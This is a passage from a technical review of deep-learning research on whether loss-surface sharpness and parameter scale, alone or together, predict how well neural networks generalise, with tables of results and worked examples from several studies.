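The full matrix is too large to compute, so they used only its diagonal and added a small constant to each entry to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. This version is only approximately invariant. They tested it on a three-layer network for MNIST and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, using test accuracy as the score. The table shows averages over three random seeds:

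| Dataset, optimiser and batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Ordinary Hessian trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD, 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST, SGD, 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST, SGD, 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| MNIST, Adam, 128 | 3,895 | 7.8 | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SGD, 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SGD, 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SGD, 512 | 802,797 | 1,658.8 | 76.6% |
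| CIFAR-10, Adam, 128 | 226,738 | 1,157.7 | 79.4% |

These numbers don't support Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that the Fisher-based measure tracks generalisation in ways that ordinary sharpness does not. On MNIST, the Fisher-based value is about 500 times the ordinary trace in every row, so the two measures rank the networks identically. Such a steady ratio suggests that the added constant was much larger than the Fisher values, in which case dividing by them had almost no effect.

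Of two CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same batch size, the one trained with Adam is flatter by the Fisher-based measure, but the one trained with SGD is flatter by the ordinary trace and was slightly more accurate. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that each optimiser may tend to find solutions that are flat by its own measure of distance. They propose an adjusted version for Adam but report no values for it. When they varied the step size on CIFAR-10, the network with the lowest Fisher-based sharpness had the worst accuracy, 60.9%, which they attribute to unstable training.

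A more accurate estimate of the Fisher matrix might not help. Shoham and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a calibrated network's Fisher matrix and Hessian are equal when both are averaged over the whole data distribution. If the matrix is invertible, the trace of G⁻¹H is then the number of weights, which is the same for every network with the same architecture.

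## Do sharpness and size together rank ordinarily trained networks correctly?

Jiang and colleagues found in 2019 that adding the weight norm to sharpness hardly improved the ranking of networks trained on true labels with different settings. Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sharpness and a measure of size together ranked most networks correctly, provided both were measured in the right way.

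### Sharpness and norm in one formula

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main collection used CIFAR-10 and varied batch size, step size, dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width. Three values for each of these seven settings gave 3⁷, or 2,187, networks. They trained this collection five times, and trained another on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), with similar results.

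Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted generalisation. The experiments also left out data augmentation, because networks trained with it often couldn't reach 0.01.

The study measured sharpness by finding the largest perturbation size, σ, that kept the training error at or below 10%. A flat network tolerates a large σ. Two of the study's measures, one using random perturbations and the other worst-case ones, come from PAC-Bayes bounds and depend mainly on the weight norm divided by σ. The table gives the granulated coefficient, which averages Kendall's τ over groups of networks that differ in only one setting. The generalisation gap is measured in error.

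| Measure | Random perturbations | Worst-case perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm divided by σ | 0.360 | 0.398 |
| 1/σ, without the norm | 0.346 | 0.406 |
| Distance from starting weights divided by σ | 0.066 | 0.248 |

The weight norm alone scored 0.052. Removing it from the formula barely changed the results, and replacing it with the distance from the starting weights made them much worse.

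In a ratio of this kind, a difference in σ can easily outweigh a difference in the norm. Suppose network X has a norm of 50 and a σ of 0.01, and network Y has a norm of 60 and a σ of 0.02. The ratios are 5,000 and 3,000, so X looks worse, as it does by 1/σ alone. The norm can reverse the order only if the sharper network's norm is smaller by a larger factor than its σ is.

With random perturbations, including the norm raised τ from 0.200 to 0.546 for networks that differed only in depth. It lowered τ from 0.056 to −0.086 for networks that differed only in width, and lowered it slightly for four of the other five settings, so the average barely changed.

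A score of 0.4 is also better than it looks. Jiang and colleagues calculated that ranking the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points would score only 0.487, because many of the gaps were close together.

One measure did better than this noisy ranking, scoring 0.516 with worst-case perturbations. It perturbs each weight roughly in proportion to its magnitude, much as adaptive sharpness does. Scale therefore seemed to help when it set the size of the perturbations, but not when it was a separate factor in the formula. The score depended on how long training lasted, and fell to 0.256 when training stopped at a loss of 0.1.

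### What an average can hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst result, not its average. If a measure always predicts the effect of nine changes in training correctly and always gets a tenth wrong, its average error is only 10%, but it will mislead anyone who relies on it for the tenth change.

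They trained about 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using 1,000 combinations of dataset, training-set size, step size, depth and width, with ten random seeds for each. They then compared combinations that differed in only one of these five settings. For each comparison, they calculated how often a measure correctly predicted which network would have the larger gap in error. They discarded differences too small to distinguish from chance variation in the test set.

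All 24 measures failed this test. For each, at least one comparison came out in the wrong direction with every seed. The PAC-Bayes measures that combine flatness with a norm also failed, although they were among the more reliable. One of these, which scales perturbations to the size of the weights, did well when depth increased from three blocks of layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Most of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10.

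A measure fails if even one comparison among hundreds is bad, which is a strict standard. The width comparisons provided little evidence, because only 328 of the 4,000 showed a clear difference in generalisation. All the networks used SGD with momentum and no weight decay, so the study doesn't test whether a norm helps when weight decay changes.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a norm can predict generalisation without causing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights giving every training example a margin of at least 1. The norm of these weights appears in a valid bound on the test error, but doubling the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any of the classifier's answers. The norm is informative only because the training method and the data together determined it. A norm may therefore rank ordinarily trained networks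 well but fail when the weights are chosen differently.

### Keeping the two numbers separate

Cheng and colleagues paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four size measures, giving sixteen pairs, so that they could avoid choosing a formula.

All four sharpness measures are adaptive. Two are the trace and the top eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, which describe very small perturbations. The other two are finite-scale versions of these. The finite-scale trace is the average rise in loss when each weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of half its own size, divided by 0.5². The finite-scale top eigenvalue comes from searching for the direction in which moving the weights both ways gives the largest sum of the two rises in loss.

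The measures of size were the weight norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms, and the function norm. The function norm is the square root of the sum of the squared centred scores, so an image with centred scores of 3, 0 and −3 adds 18 to the sum.

They tested these pairs on twelve combinations of dataset, architecture and optimiser. Eight used CIFAR-10 to train an 18-layer ResNet or a 13-layer VGG network, with or without batch normalisation, using either SGD or AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. The other four used CIFAR-100 to train a Wide ResNet with or without batch normalisation, or a vision transformer with or without layer normalisation.

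In each setting, at least 48 networks were trained with different step sizes, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. Only those with a training loss of at most 0.01 were kept, which left between 24 and 58 per setting. The generalisation gap is measured in loss.

If sharpness and size both matter, a network that is both flatter and smaller than another should have the smaller gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of such cases in which it has the larger gap. Here are four invented networks:

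| Network | Sharpness | Size | Gap (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |

A is flatter and smaller than both B and D and, as expected, has a smaller generalisation gap than either. C is flatter and smaller than D but has a larger gap, so one of these three pairs contradicts the prediction. The other three pairs don't count because one network is flatter and the other is smaller, and ranking them would require a formula that combines sharpness and size.

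### Results for each architecture

The table gives the contradiction rates when Cheng and colleagues paired the finite-scale trace with each measure of size. They did not calculate the path norm or spectral norms for transformers.

| Setting | Function norm | Weight norm | Path norm | Spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 14.0% |
| VGG, SGD | 2.8% | 6.0% | 16.8% | 21.0% |
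| ResNet without batch norm, SGD | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| VGG without batch norm, SGD | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| ResNet, AdamW | 3.6% | 10.1% | 29.3% | 12.7% |
| VGG, AdamW | 6.7% | 7.3% | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| ResNet without batch norm, AdamW | 6.0% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| VGG without batch norm, AdamW | 6.0% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Wide ResNet, SGD | 1.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Wide ResNet without batch norm, SGD | 31.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% | 38.5% |
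| Transformer, AdamW | 9.4% | 7.0% | – | – |
| Transformer without layer norm, AdamW | 12.8% | 39.5% | – | – |

With the function norm, the rate was below 13% in eleven of the twelve settings. In nine of them, the function norm was also the best measure to combine with the finite-scale trace. The weight norm did almost as well in many settings, even though rescaling can change it without changing the function. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay keeps the weights of different layers in balance, so the networks compared don't differ much in this way.

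Combining sharpness and size fails most clearly on the Wide ResNet without batch normalisation. All sixteen combinations put at least 27.7% of network pairs in the wrong order, compared with 29.1% for the function norm alone, so sharpness added almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would solve the problem or a third factor is at work.

### Small and large perturbations

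The size of the perturbation often mattered more than the choice of a second measure. On its own, the adaptive Hessian trace misranked more than half of all pairs in ten of the twelve settings, and 84.8% of pairs for the transformer with layer normalisation. The finite-scale trace misranked fewer than half in every setting, and only 5.8% for the Wide ResNet with batch normalisation.

The pairs improved in the same way. For the ResNet trained with SGD and without batch normalisation, replacing the small-perturbation trace with the finite-scale trace cut the contradiction rate from 49.5% to 3.4% when the trace was paired with the weight norm. Cheng and colleagues' choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue usually made much less difference.

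Confident predictions may explain part of this. In the one-weight logistic classifier from earlier, whose margin equals its weight, doubling the weight from 10 to 20 reduces the adaptive curvature from about 0.0045 to 0.0000008, because the loss is almost flat so far from a mistake. Noise with a standard deviation of half the weight changes the answer about 2% of the time at either weight, but the loss on a wrong answer is larger when the outputs are larger, so the average rise in loss increases from about 0.06 to 0.09. A more confident classifier therefore looks flatter under small perturbations but can look sharper under large ones.

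Unlike Andriushchenko and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues did not test normalised scores, so their sharpness measures still depend on how large the outputs are.

### Pooling different architectures

A measure that works for one architecture may not be comparable across several. Cheng and colleagues therefore combined networks from different settings and calculated the rates again. The last two columns pair the finite-scale trace with a measure of size:

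| Pool | Networks | Function norm alone | With function norm | With weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four CIFAR-10 architectures, SGD | 152 | 12.0% | 2.1% | 29.9% |
| The same four, SGD and AdamW | 309 | 11.8% | 6.6% | 27.0% |
| Three architectures with batch norm, both datasets, SGD | 88 | 16.2% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| Six architectures, both datasets, SGD | 223 | 10.2% | 2.7% | 30.7% |

Versions with and without batch normalisation count as different architectures here. The function norm remained reliable in every pool, but the weight norm did not. In the first pool, the contradiction rate was 2.1% with the function norm and 29.9% with the weight norm, although the weight norm's rate was at most 6.0% in each of the four settings separately.

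The weight norm did best in the pool where every network had batch normalisation. This suggests that its errors come largely from comparing networks that have batch normalisation with networks that don't, since batch normalisation allows weights to grow without affecting the outputs. The function norm avoids this problem because it depends only on the outputs.

Two of the pools mix datasets, which makes them an easier test for the function norm. A network has ten scores per image on CIFAR-10 and a hundred on CIFAR-100, so if individual scores are about the same size, the function norm is about three times as large on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is also harder, so its generalisation gaps will usually be larger. In the pool of six, about 44% of pairs compare networks trained on different datasets, and a measure could rank many of these correctly just by being larger on CIFAR-100. The first pool doesn't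 have this problem, because it contains only CIFAR-10 networks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues would exclude all the pools because networks with different architectures don't share a loss surface. This objection matters less if the aim is a measure that works across architectures.

### How low should the contradiction rate be?

Cheng and colleagues compare the contradiction rates with the error rates of single measures and conclude that sharpness and size provide complementary information. For the VGG network trained with SGD, the finite-scale trace is wrong on 21.2% of pairs and the function norm on 24.1%, but the two together are wrong on 2.8%.

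This comparison gives the combination an advantage, because a single measure has to rank every pair, while the contradiction rate covers only the pairs on which both measures agree. Any two reasonably accurate measures will be right more often when they agree. A fairer standard is the contradiction rate we would expect if the two measures made their mistakes independently, but Cheng and colleagues do not calculate it.

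Suppose that sharpness is wrong on a share a of pairs and size on a share b. With independent errors, both are wrong on ab of the pairs and both are right on (1 − a)(1 − b). These are the only cases in which they agree, so the expected contradiction rate is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

For the VGG network, both would be wrong on 5.1% of pairs and both right on 59.8%, so the expected rate is 5.1/64.9, or 7.9%. The observed rate of 2.8% is much lower. The table applies the same calculation to all twelve settings:

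| Setting | Finite-scale trace alone | Function norm alone | Expected together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | 13.3% | 25.7% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG, SGD | 21.2% | 24.1% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| ResNet without batch norm, SGD | 19.1% | 16.2% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG without batch norm, SGD | 17.5% | 13.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| ResNet, AdamW | 38.3% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| VGG, AdamW | 21.3% | 12.6% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
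| ResNet without batch norm, AdamW | 14.8% | 13.8% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| VGG without batch norm, AdamW | 20.1% | 24.6% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Wide ResNet, SGD | 5.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet without batch norm, SGD | 46.3% | 29.1% | 26.1% | 31.3% |
| Transformer, AdamW | 26.6% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 9.4% |
| Transformer without layer norm, AdamW | 32.0% | 17.2% | 8.9% | 12.8% |

The observed rate is lower than expected in five settings and higher in seven. For the transformer with layer normalisation, it is 9.4%, twice the expected 4.7%.

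If the gap depended only on sharpness and size and increased with each, sharpness would order a pair wrongly only when a difference in size outweighed it. The two measures would then never both be wrong about the same pair, and the contradiction rate would be zero. Rates well below the expected one are evidence that the gap depends on sharpness and size in this way. Rates above it mean that the two measures tend to be wrong about the same pairs, as they would if both missed a third influence on the gap.

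The calculation is only a rough guide because each network appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. A rate near the expected one also doesn't make the second measure useless, because agreement between two independent measures is still informative. But in more than half the settings, the results do not show that sharpness and function norm compensate for each other's errors.

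The small-perturbation trace gives stronger evidence for the combination. Paired with the function norm, it has a lower rate than expected in ten of the twelve settings. For the ResNet with batch normalisation trained with SGD, the trace alone is wrong on 55.4% of pairs, while the two measures together have an expected rate of about 30% and an observed rate of 1.2%. This fits the logistic example, in which larger outputs lower the curvature and so hide a confident network's sharpness, and allowing for output size corrects the error.

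However, the separate and joint error rates of these two measures imply that they rank only about 19% of pairs of these networks in the same order. In the other 81%, one network is flatter and the other has smaller outputs, so the combination makes no prediction. With the finite-scale trace, the two measures agree on about 63% of pairs. This makes the combination much more useful, even though it reduces each measure's error by less.

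### Measuring the gap in loss

The function norm may also predict the gap partly because Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, which depends on the size of a network's outputs as well as its accuracy. Suppose there are two labels and two networks each misclassify 10% of the test images. If the margin on every mistake is −3 for one network and −6 for the other, the mistakes add about 0.30 to the first network's test loss and 0.60 to the second's. The second network has a larger gap in loss, although the two are equally accurate. Its larger outputs will usually give it a larger function norm too, so ranking the networks by function norm puts them in the correct order.

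The rule for selecting networks adds to this problem. Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss close to 0.01, whereas Cheng and colleagues included every network with a loss of 0.01 or less. With two labels, a margin of 4.6 on every training example gives a loss of 0.01, and a margin of 9.2 gives a loss of 0.0001. Both networks would qualify, although the second has outputs twice as large. A network that trained for longer can therefore have a larger function norm and a larger gap in loss just because its outputs kept growing. Cheng and colleagues did not test training loss as a measure, so we can't tell from their results how much of the ranking it would have predicted.

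The finite-scale trace may benefit in the same way, since large perturbations raise the loss more when the outputs are larger. That would also help explain why it often fails on the same pairs as the function norm. Either measure might still do well if the gap were measured in error, because larger outputs can accompany real differences in accuracy. Weight decay, for example, affects both. But the low contradiction rates can't be taken as evidence about accuracy until someone recalculates them using error.

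### Did the single formula hide the effect?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found little benefit from the norm partly because it combined sharpness and size in one formula. They did not test that formula on their own networks, so other differences between the studies could also explain the result. Jiang and colleagues measured the gap in error, did not test the function norm, and varied dropout, depth and width, which Cheng and colleagues kept fixed within each setting.

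How well the measure ranks networks depends heavily on which training setting varies. When only the step size varied, worst-case sharpness combined with the norm had a τ of 0.716 in the earlier study, so about 14% of pairs were in the wrong order. That share was about 20% when only weight decay varied and about 23% when only batch size varied. When only dropout varied, τ was −0.359, so about 68% of pairs were in the wrong order. The old formula therefore worked fairly well for the kinds of change that Cheng and colleagues studied, and much of its low average came from other kinds of change.

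Cheng and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum of sharpness and size to the gaps and scored it by R², the share of the variation in the gaps that the fit accounts for. For the VGG network with batch normalisation trained with SGD, R² was 0.82 for the finite-scale trace alone, 0.30 for the function norm alone and 0.97 for the two together. For the transformer with layer normalisation, adding the trace to the function norm raised R² only from 0.80 to 0.82. Adding a second measure can never lower R² on the networks used for the fit.

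The weights in these sums were fitted separately for each setting. In the pool of SGD and AdamW networks, the best single weighted sum had an R² of only 0.32, although the contradiction rate was still low, at 6.6%. A formula with fixed weights can therefore fit poorly across optimisers even when sharpness and size correctly rank most of the pairs on which they agree.

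## What happens when training changes only one of the two?

Correlations across many networks can't show whether sharpness or parameter scale causes a difference in generalisation, because many training settings affect both. More direct evidence comes from experiments that change one setting and measure its effect on each factor. In one set of experiments on small networks, lowering either factor while the other stayed about the same reduced the generalisation gap. Other experiments made networks flatter without improving them, or improved them while making them sharper.

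### How a new input can act like a change of weights

*Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization* (Feng, Zhang and Tu, 2022) starts from the fact that a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so a change in the inputs can have the same effect as a change in the weights.

Suppose a unit has weights (3, 1) and a training image gives it the inputs (1, 2), so its weighted sum is 5. A test image gives it the inputs (2, 2), so the sum is 8. The unit would also reach 8 on the training image if its weights were (3.6, 2.2). Other weights would work too, such as (6, 1), but (3.6, 2.2) is the closest to the original weights.

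In general, if a unit has weights w, and its inputs are a for the training image and a′ for the test image, the smallest matching change in its weights is

Δw = a × [w · (a′ − a)] / ‖a‖².

If every unit in the layer changes its weights in this way, the rest of the network receives the same signals from the training image as it originally did from the test image. When the two images have the same label, the loss is also the same. Feng and colleagues call this the activity-weight duality.

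In the formula, doubling w doubles Δw, so the same difference between two images corresponds to a longer move through weight space when the weights are larger.

### Splitting the gap into sharpness and size

Feng and colleagues pair each test image with the nearest training image that has the same label. The average difference in loss within these pairs is close to the generalisation gap in loss. By the duality, each difference is also the change in loss on the training image when the weights move by Δw. This change equals the length of Δw times the average slope of the loss along the move.

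They then split each move into its components along the principal directions of the layer's Hessian. This gives

gap ≈ Σ c_n × σ_g,n × σ_w,n,

where the sum covers all directions n. The sharpness term, σ_g,n, is the standard deviation of the slope in direction n across the pairs. The size term, σ_w,n, is the standard deviation of the weight changes in that direction. The factor c_n, which lies between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the slopes and the weight changes. The formula leaves out a term for the average slope and the average weight change, both of which were small in their tests.

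An argument from units also suggests that sharpness must be combined with another quantity. The width of a minimum is a distance in weight space, but the generalisation gap is a difference in loss. A minimum is wide only relative to some other distance in weight space. Feng and colleagues use the typical weight change that corresponds to moving from a training image to a test image.

Rescaling also leaves the product unchanged. Suppose the sharpness term is 2 and the size term is 0.1, giving a product of 0.2. Multiplying the layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the sharpness term to 0.2 and the size term to 1, so the product is still 0.2.

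### Changing one factor at a time

The main tests used a network with two hidden layers of 30 units each, trained on 400 MNIST images per digit. The analysis covers the 900 weights between the hidden layers. Training stopped when the loss first reached 0.0005, so every network fitted its training data about equally well. Feng and colleagues averaged each result over ten runs:

| Change in training | Sharpness | Size | Generalisation gap (loss) |
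|---|---|---|---|
| Larger steps (0.005 to 0.1) | Lower in the sharpest directions | About the same | Smaller, mainly in the sharp directions |
| Smaller batches | Lower in the sharpest directions | About the same | Smaller, mainly in the sharp directions |
| Stronger weight decay (0 to 0.02) | About the same | Smaller | Smaller, mainly in the flat directions |
| Smaller starting weights | About the same | Smaller | Smaller, mainly in the flat directions |

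In one example, the ten sharpest directions accounted for about half the gap. The other 890 were much flatter but numerous enough to account for the rest. A measure based only on the sharpest directions, such as the top eigenvalue, would therefore miss about half the gap in that example, including most of the part that weight decay reduces.

These results have an important limitation. The slope for each pair is the difference between its test and training losses, divided by the length of the weight change. Both the sharpness term and the size term therefore depend on test data, so the formula can't predict how well a network will generalise. This dependence also makes some of the results unsurprising, because if the weight changes stay the same and the test loss falls, the average slope has to fall too, whatever caused the improvement.

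Comparisons with measures that don't use test data make the results more convincing. The sharpness term rose with the Hessian eigenvalue, both across directions and across training settings. The ordinary weight norm stayed roughly constant when the step size or batch size changed, but changed substantially with weight decay and the size of the starting weights. The experiments therefore separated sharpness from parameter scale, at least in these networks.

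The evidence from larger networks is narrower. Feng and colleagues compared two ways of training with many processors. In the standard method, all processors compute their updates from the same weights. In the decentralised method, each processor has slightly different weights, which adds noise to training. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the decentralised method raised test accuracy from 92.70% to 94.34%. It also lowered the sharpness term in the sharpest directions, while the size term stayed about the same. They analysed only the final layer because the exact duality doesn't apply to convolutional layers.

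### Dropout and wrong labels

Some changes to training affect both factors. As Feng and colleagues increased dropout, the sharpest directions flattened at first and then stopped changing, but the size term kept growing. The gap therefore fell and then rose.

Wrong labels changed both size and sharpness. When Feng and colleagues gave random labels to between 10% and 25% of the training images, the gap grew, as expected. The size term also grew, and most directions became sharper, but the few sharpest became flatter. Almost all of the increase in the gap came from the directions that had been flat. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network needs every direction in weight space to memorise the wrong labels.

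This could help explain why worst-case sharpness did not follow test error in the 2017 experiments with a growing set of random labels. Worst-case sharpness depends mainly on the sharpest directions, which flattened here. However, the networks were very different, and nobody has repeated this analysis on the 2017 networks.

The correlation c_n also rose with the share of wrong labels and fell as the training set grew, but it stayed roughly constant when only the training method changed. Sharpness and size may therefore be enough to compare networks trained on the same data, but this formula needs a third factor when the data change.

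### Flatter networks that are no better

If low sharpness itself improves generalisation, it shouldn't matter which training setting lowers it. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) tested this for the top eigenvalue in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. In most of their experiments, they trained an 11-layer VGG network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of the training images correctly. Differences in test accuracy are therefore almost the same as differences in the gap between training and test error.

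With batches of 100, larger steps lowered the top eigenvalue and raised test accuracy, as Feng and colleagues would expect. With batches of 5,000, larger steps still lowered the eigenvalue, but accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain point. Some networks trained with large batches had about the same top eigenvalue as networks trained with small batches, yet were much less accurate.

The stability limit explains why the eigenvalue kept falling. With very large batches, SGD behaves almost like ordinary gradient descent, and the top eigenvalue settles close to 2/η, where η is the step size. A step size of 0.005 would give an eigenvalue of about 400, and 0.05 would give about 40. The eigenvalue then mostly reflects the step size and contains little information about how good the solution is.

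Kaur and colleagues also increased the step size and the batch size together. For example, steps of 0.005 with batches of 100 have the same ratio as steps of 0.025 with batches of 500. Networks trained with the same ratio had similar test accuracy, but those trained with larger steps had lower top eigenvalues. Feng and colleagues also found that the generalisation gap depended on this ratio. They attribute the effect to noise in SGD, which grows with the ratio and pushes the network away from sharp minima. The top eigenvalue can't explain how the ratio affects generalisation, because it changed even when the ratio was the same and the accuracy was similar.

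Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) gave a similar result. A stronger sharpness penalty lowered the eigenvalue at both batch sizes, but accuracy improved only with small batches and fell slightly with large ones. With batch normalisation, SAM helped at both batch sizes, although that comparison used only one random seed.

Batch normalisation changed accuracy without a matching change in sharpness. At the same step size and batch size, networks with and without it usually had similar top eigenvalues, but those with it were less accurate at small step sizes and more accurate at large ones.

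Kaur and colleagues did not measure the size of the weights, so a difference in size could explain some of these results, most plausibly the one for dropout. In a network with two hidden layers trained on Fashion-MNIST, dropping 70% of the units gave a lower top eigenvalue than dropping 10%, but worse test accuracy. Feng and colleagues found that heavy dropout increases the size term, which would explain the worse accuracy. The large-batch results are harder to explain this way, because a larger step size left the size term about the same in Feng and colleagues' tests.

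The results also concern only the top eigenvalue, and Kaur and colleagues warn that they may not hold for other measures, such as the Hessian trace. But at least one failure affects several measures. When Zhang, Reid and colleagues switched their small network from SGD to Adam, worst-case sharpness and two Hessian-based measures all stopped correlating with generalisation. The measures still agreed with one another, so choosing a different one of them would not have helped.

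### Sharper networks that generalise better

Early evidence suggested that networks that generalise better can also be sharper. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) measured the top eigenvalue of a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger batches gave larger eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues had reported. But the regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than the unregularised ones, even though they generalised better.

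Granziol found that weight decay raised the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, from 0.12 to 0.16 in a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST. It also cut the generalisation gap in error from about 2.5 percentage points to almost zero. The increase in sharpness seems to contradict Feng and colleagues' finding that weight decay leaves sharpness about the same.

The stopping rules probably explain much of the disagreement. Granziol trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. Without weight decay, the margins can grow further in that time, which lowers the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. Feng and colleagues stopped every network at the same training loss, which limits such differences.

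Mason-Williams and colleagues made the broadest comparison of standard training methods. They trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer networks on three image datasets, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. For each of ten random seeds, all versions had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, so differences between them came from the training method. These are the averages for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

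| Training method | Gap (error, percentage points) | Training accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.1 | 100% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 27.9 | 100% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 20.6 | 100% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 19.8 | 100% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 10.4 | 99.0% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 6.9 | 97.7% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

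(Each training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and gap.) On both sharpness measures, a higher value means a sharper network, so the order is almost exactly the reverse of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. Layer-by-layer rescaling can't explain this, because it changes neither measure. Both measures also take the size of the weights into account, so multiplying sharpness by scale doesn't solve the problem.

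However, the networks did not fit their training data equally well. Each trained for 100 passes through the data, and those trained with augmentation still made some mistakes on it at the end. Relative flatness was measured only for the final layer, where the curvature of the cross-entropy loss depends on the predicted probabilities and the layer's inputs, but not on the labels. This curvature is close to zero when the network is very confident. Augmentation makes the training images harder to fit, so the network ends up less confident and therefore sharper by this measure.

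Another of their experiments suggests that this effect is large. They trained the same ResNet on random labels until it memorised them all. Its relative flatness was 47, only slightly above the 34 measured for networks trained on true labels in that experiment. By this measure, a network that had learned nothing useful was about 60 times flatter than the augmented network, which classified 88.6% of test images correctly. The measure seems to depend more on how confidently a network fits its training images than on whether it generalises.

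Training with a stronger form of SAM has the same problem. SAM looks for the highest loss within a set distance of the current weights, and Mason-Williams and colleagues varied that distance. At 0.25, test accuracy was 83.5%, the best in this series, and relative flatness was 4,876, but training accuracy was only about 93%. At 0.5, training accuracy was about 65%, so the small gap of 1.6 points between training and test accuracy mainly reflects a failure to learn the training data. At the smallest distance, 0.0025, the network was slightly flatter than the baseline and performed slightly better.

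Changing the step size gave more support to flatness as a predictor of generalisation. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the baseline's gap from 28.1 to 16.2 points and its relative flatness from 35 to 17, which agrees with Feng and colleagues. But even at the larger step size, the augmented networks had a gap of only 7.6 points despite being much sharper than the baseline.

Weight decay made the ResNet in the table sharper without a clear effect on the gap. But the test was weak, because the steps were so small that decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 10% over the whole run. Feng and colleagues used decay up to 40 times as strong and steps 100 times as large. When Mason-Williams and colleagues used steps of 0.01 and batches of 128, weight decay reduced the gap from 15.0 to 12.7 points and raised relative flatness from 9 to 355. With the same steps but batches of 256, it did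 not reduce the gap.

Sharpness can also change while generalisation stays the same. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the networks became sharper by both measures but still classified every training and test point correctly. They conclude that sharpness partly reflects how tightly a network's decision boundary has to fit between the classes. A sharper network may have memorised its data or learned a task that requires more precision. They leave open what causes the link between training method, learned function and sharpness.

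### Penalties and predictors

SAM and weight decay can improve a network even if sharpness and the weight norm are poor predictors of generalisation. Cheng and colleagues separate two questions: whether penalising a quantity during training gives a better network in a particular setting, and whether, among many trained networks, those with lower values of that quantity consistently generalise better.

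A penalty affects every step of training and so changes which function the network learns. It can therefore succeed for reasons unrelated to the final value of the penalised quantity. In the ResNet experiments above, SAM reduced the gap by more than seven points, but its networks were sharper than the baseline by both measures. SAM only lowers the loss at nearby points in weight space during training, which doesn't guarantee low final sharpness on every measure. Wen and colleagues' experiments with layer normalisation also suggest that SAM's success depends on more than flatness.

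Cheng and colleagues expect a quantity that ranks many networks correctly to be a promising penalty for training, though not necessarily the best one in every case. But lowering that quantity directly may achieve nothing. For example, halving all of a trained classifier's scores halves its function norm without changing any of its answers.
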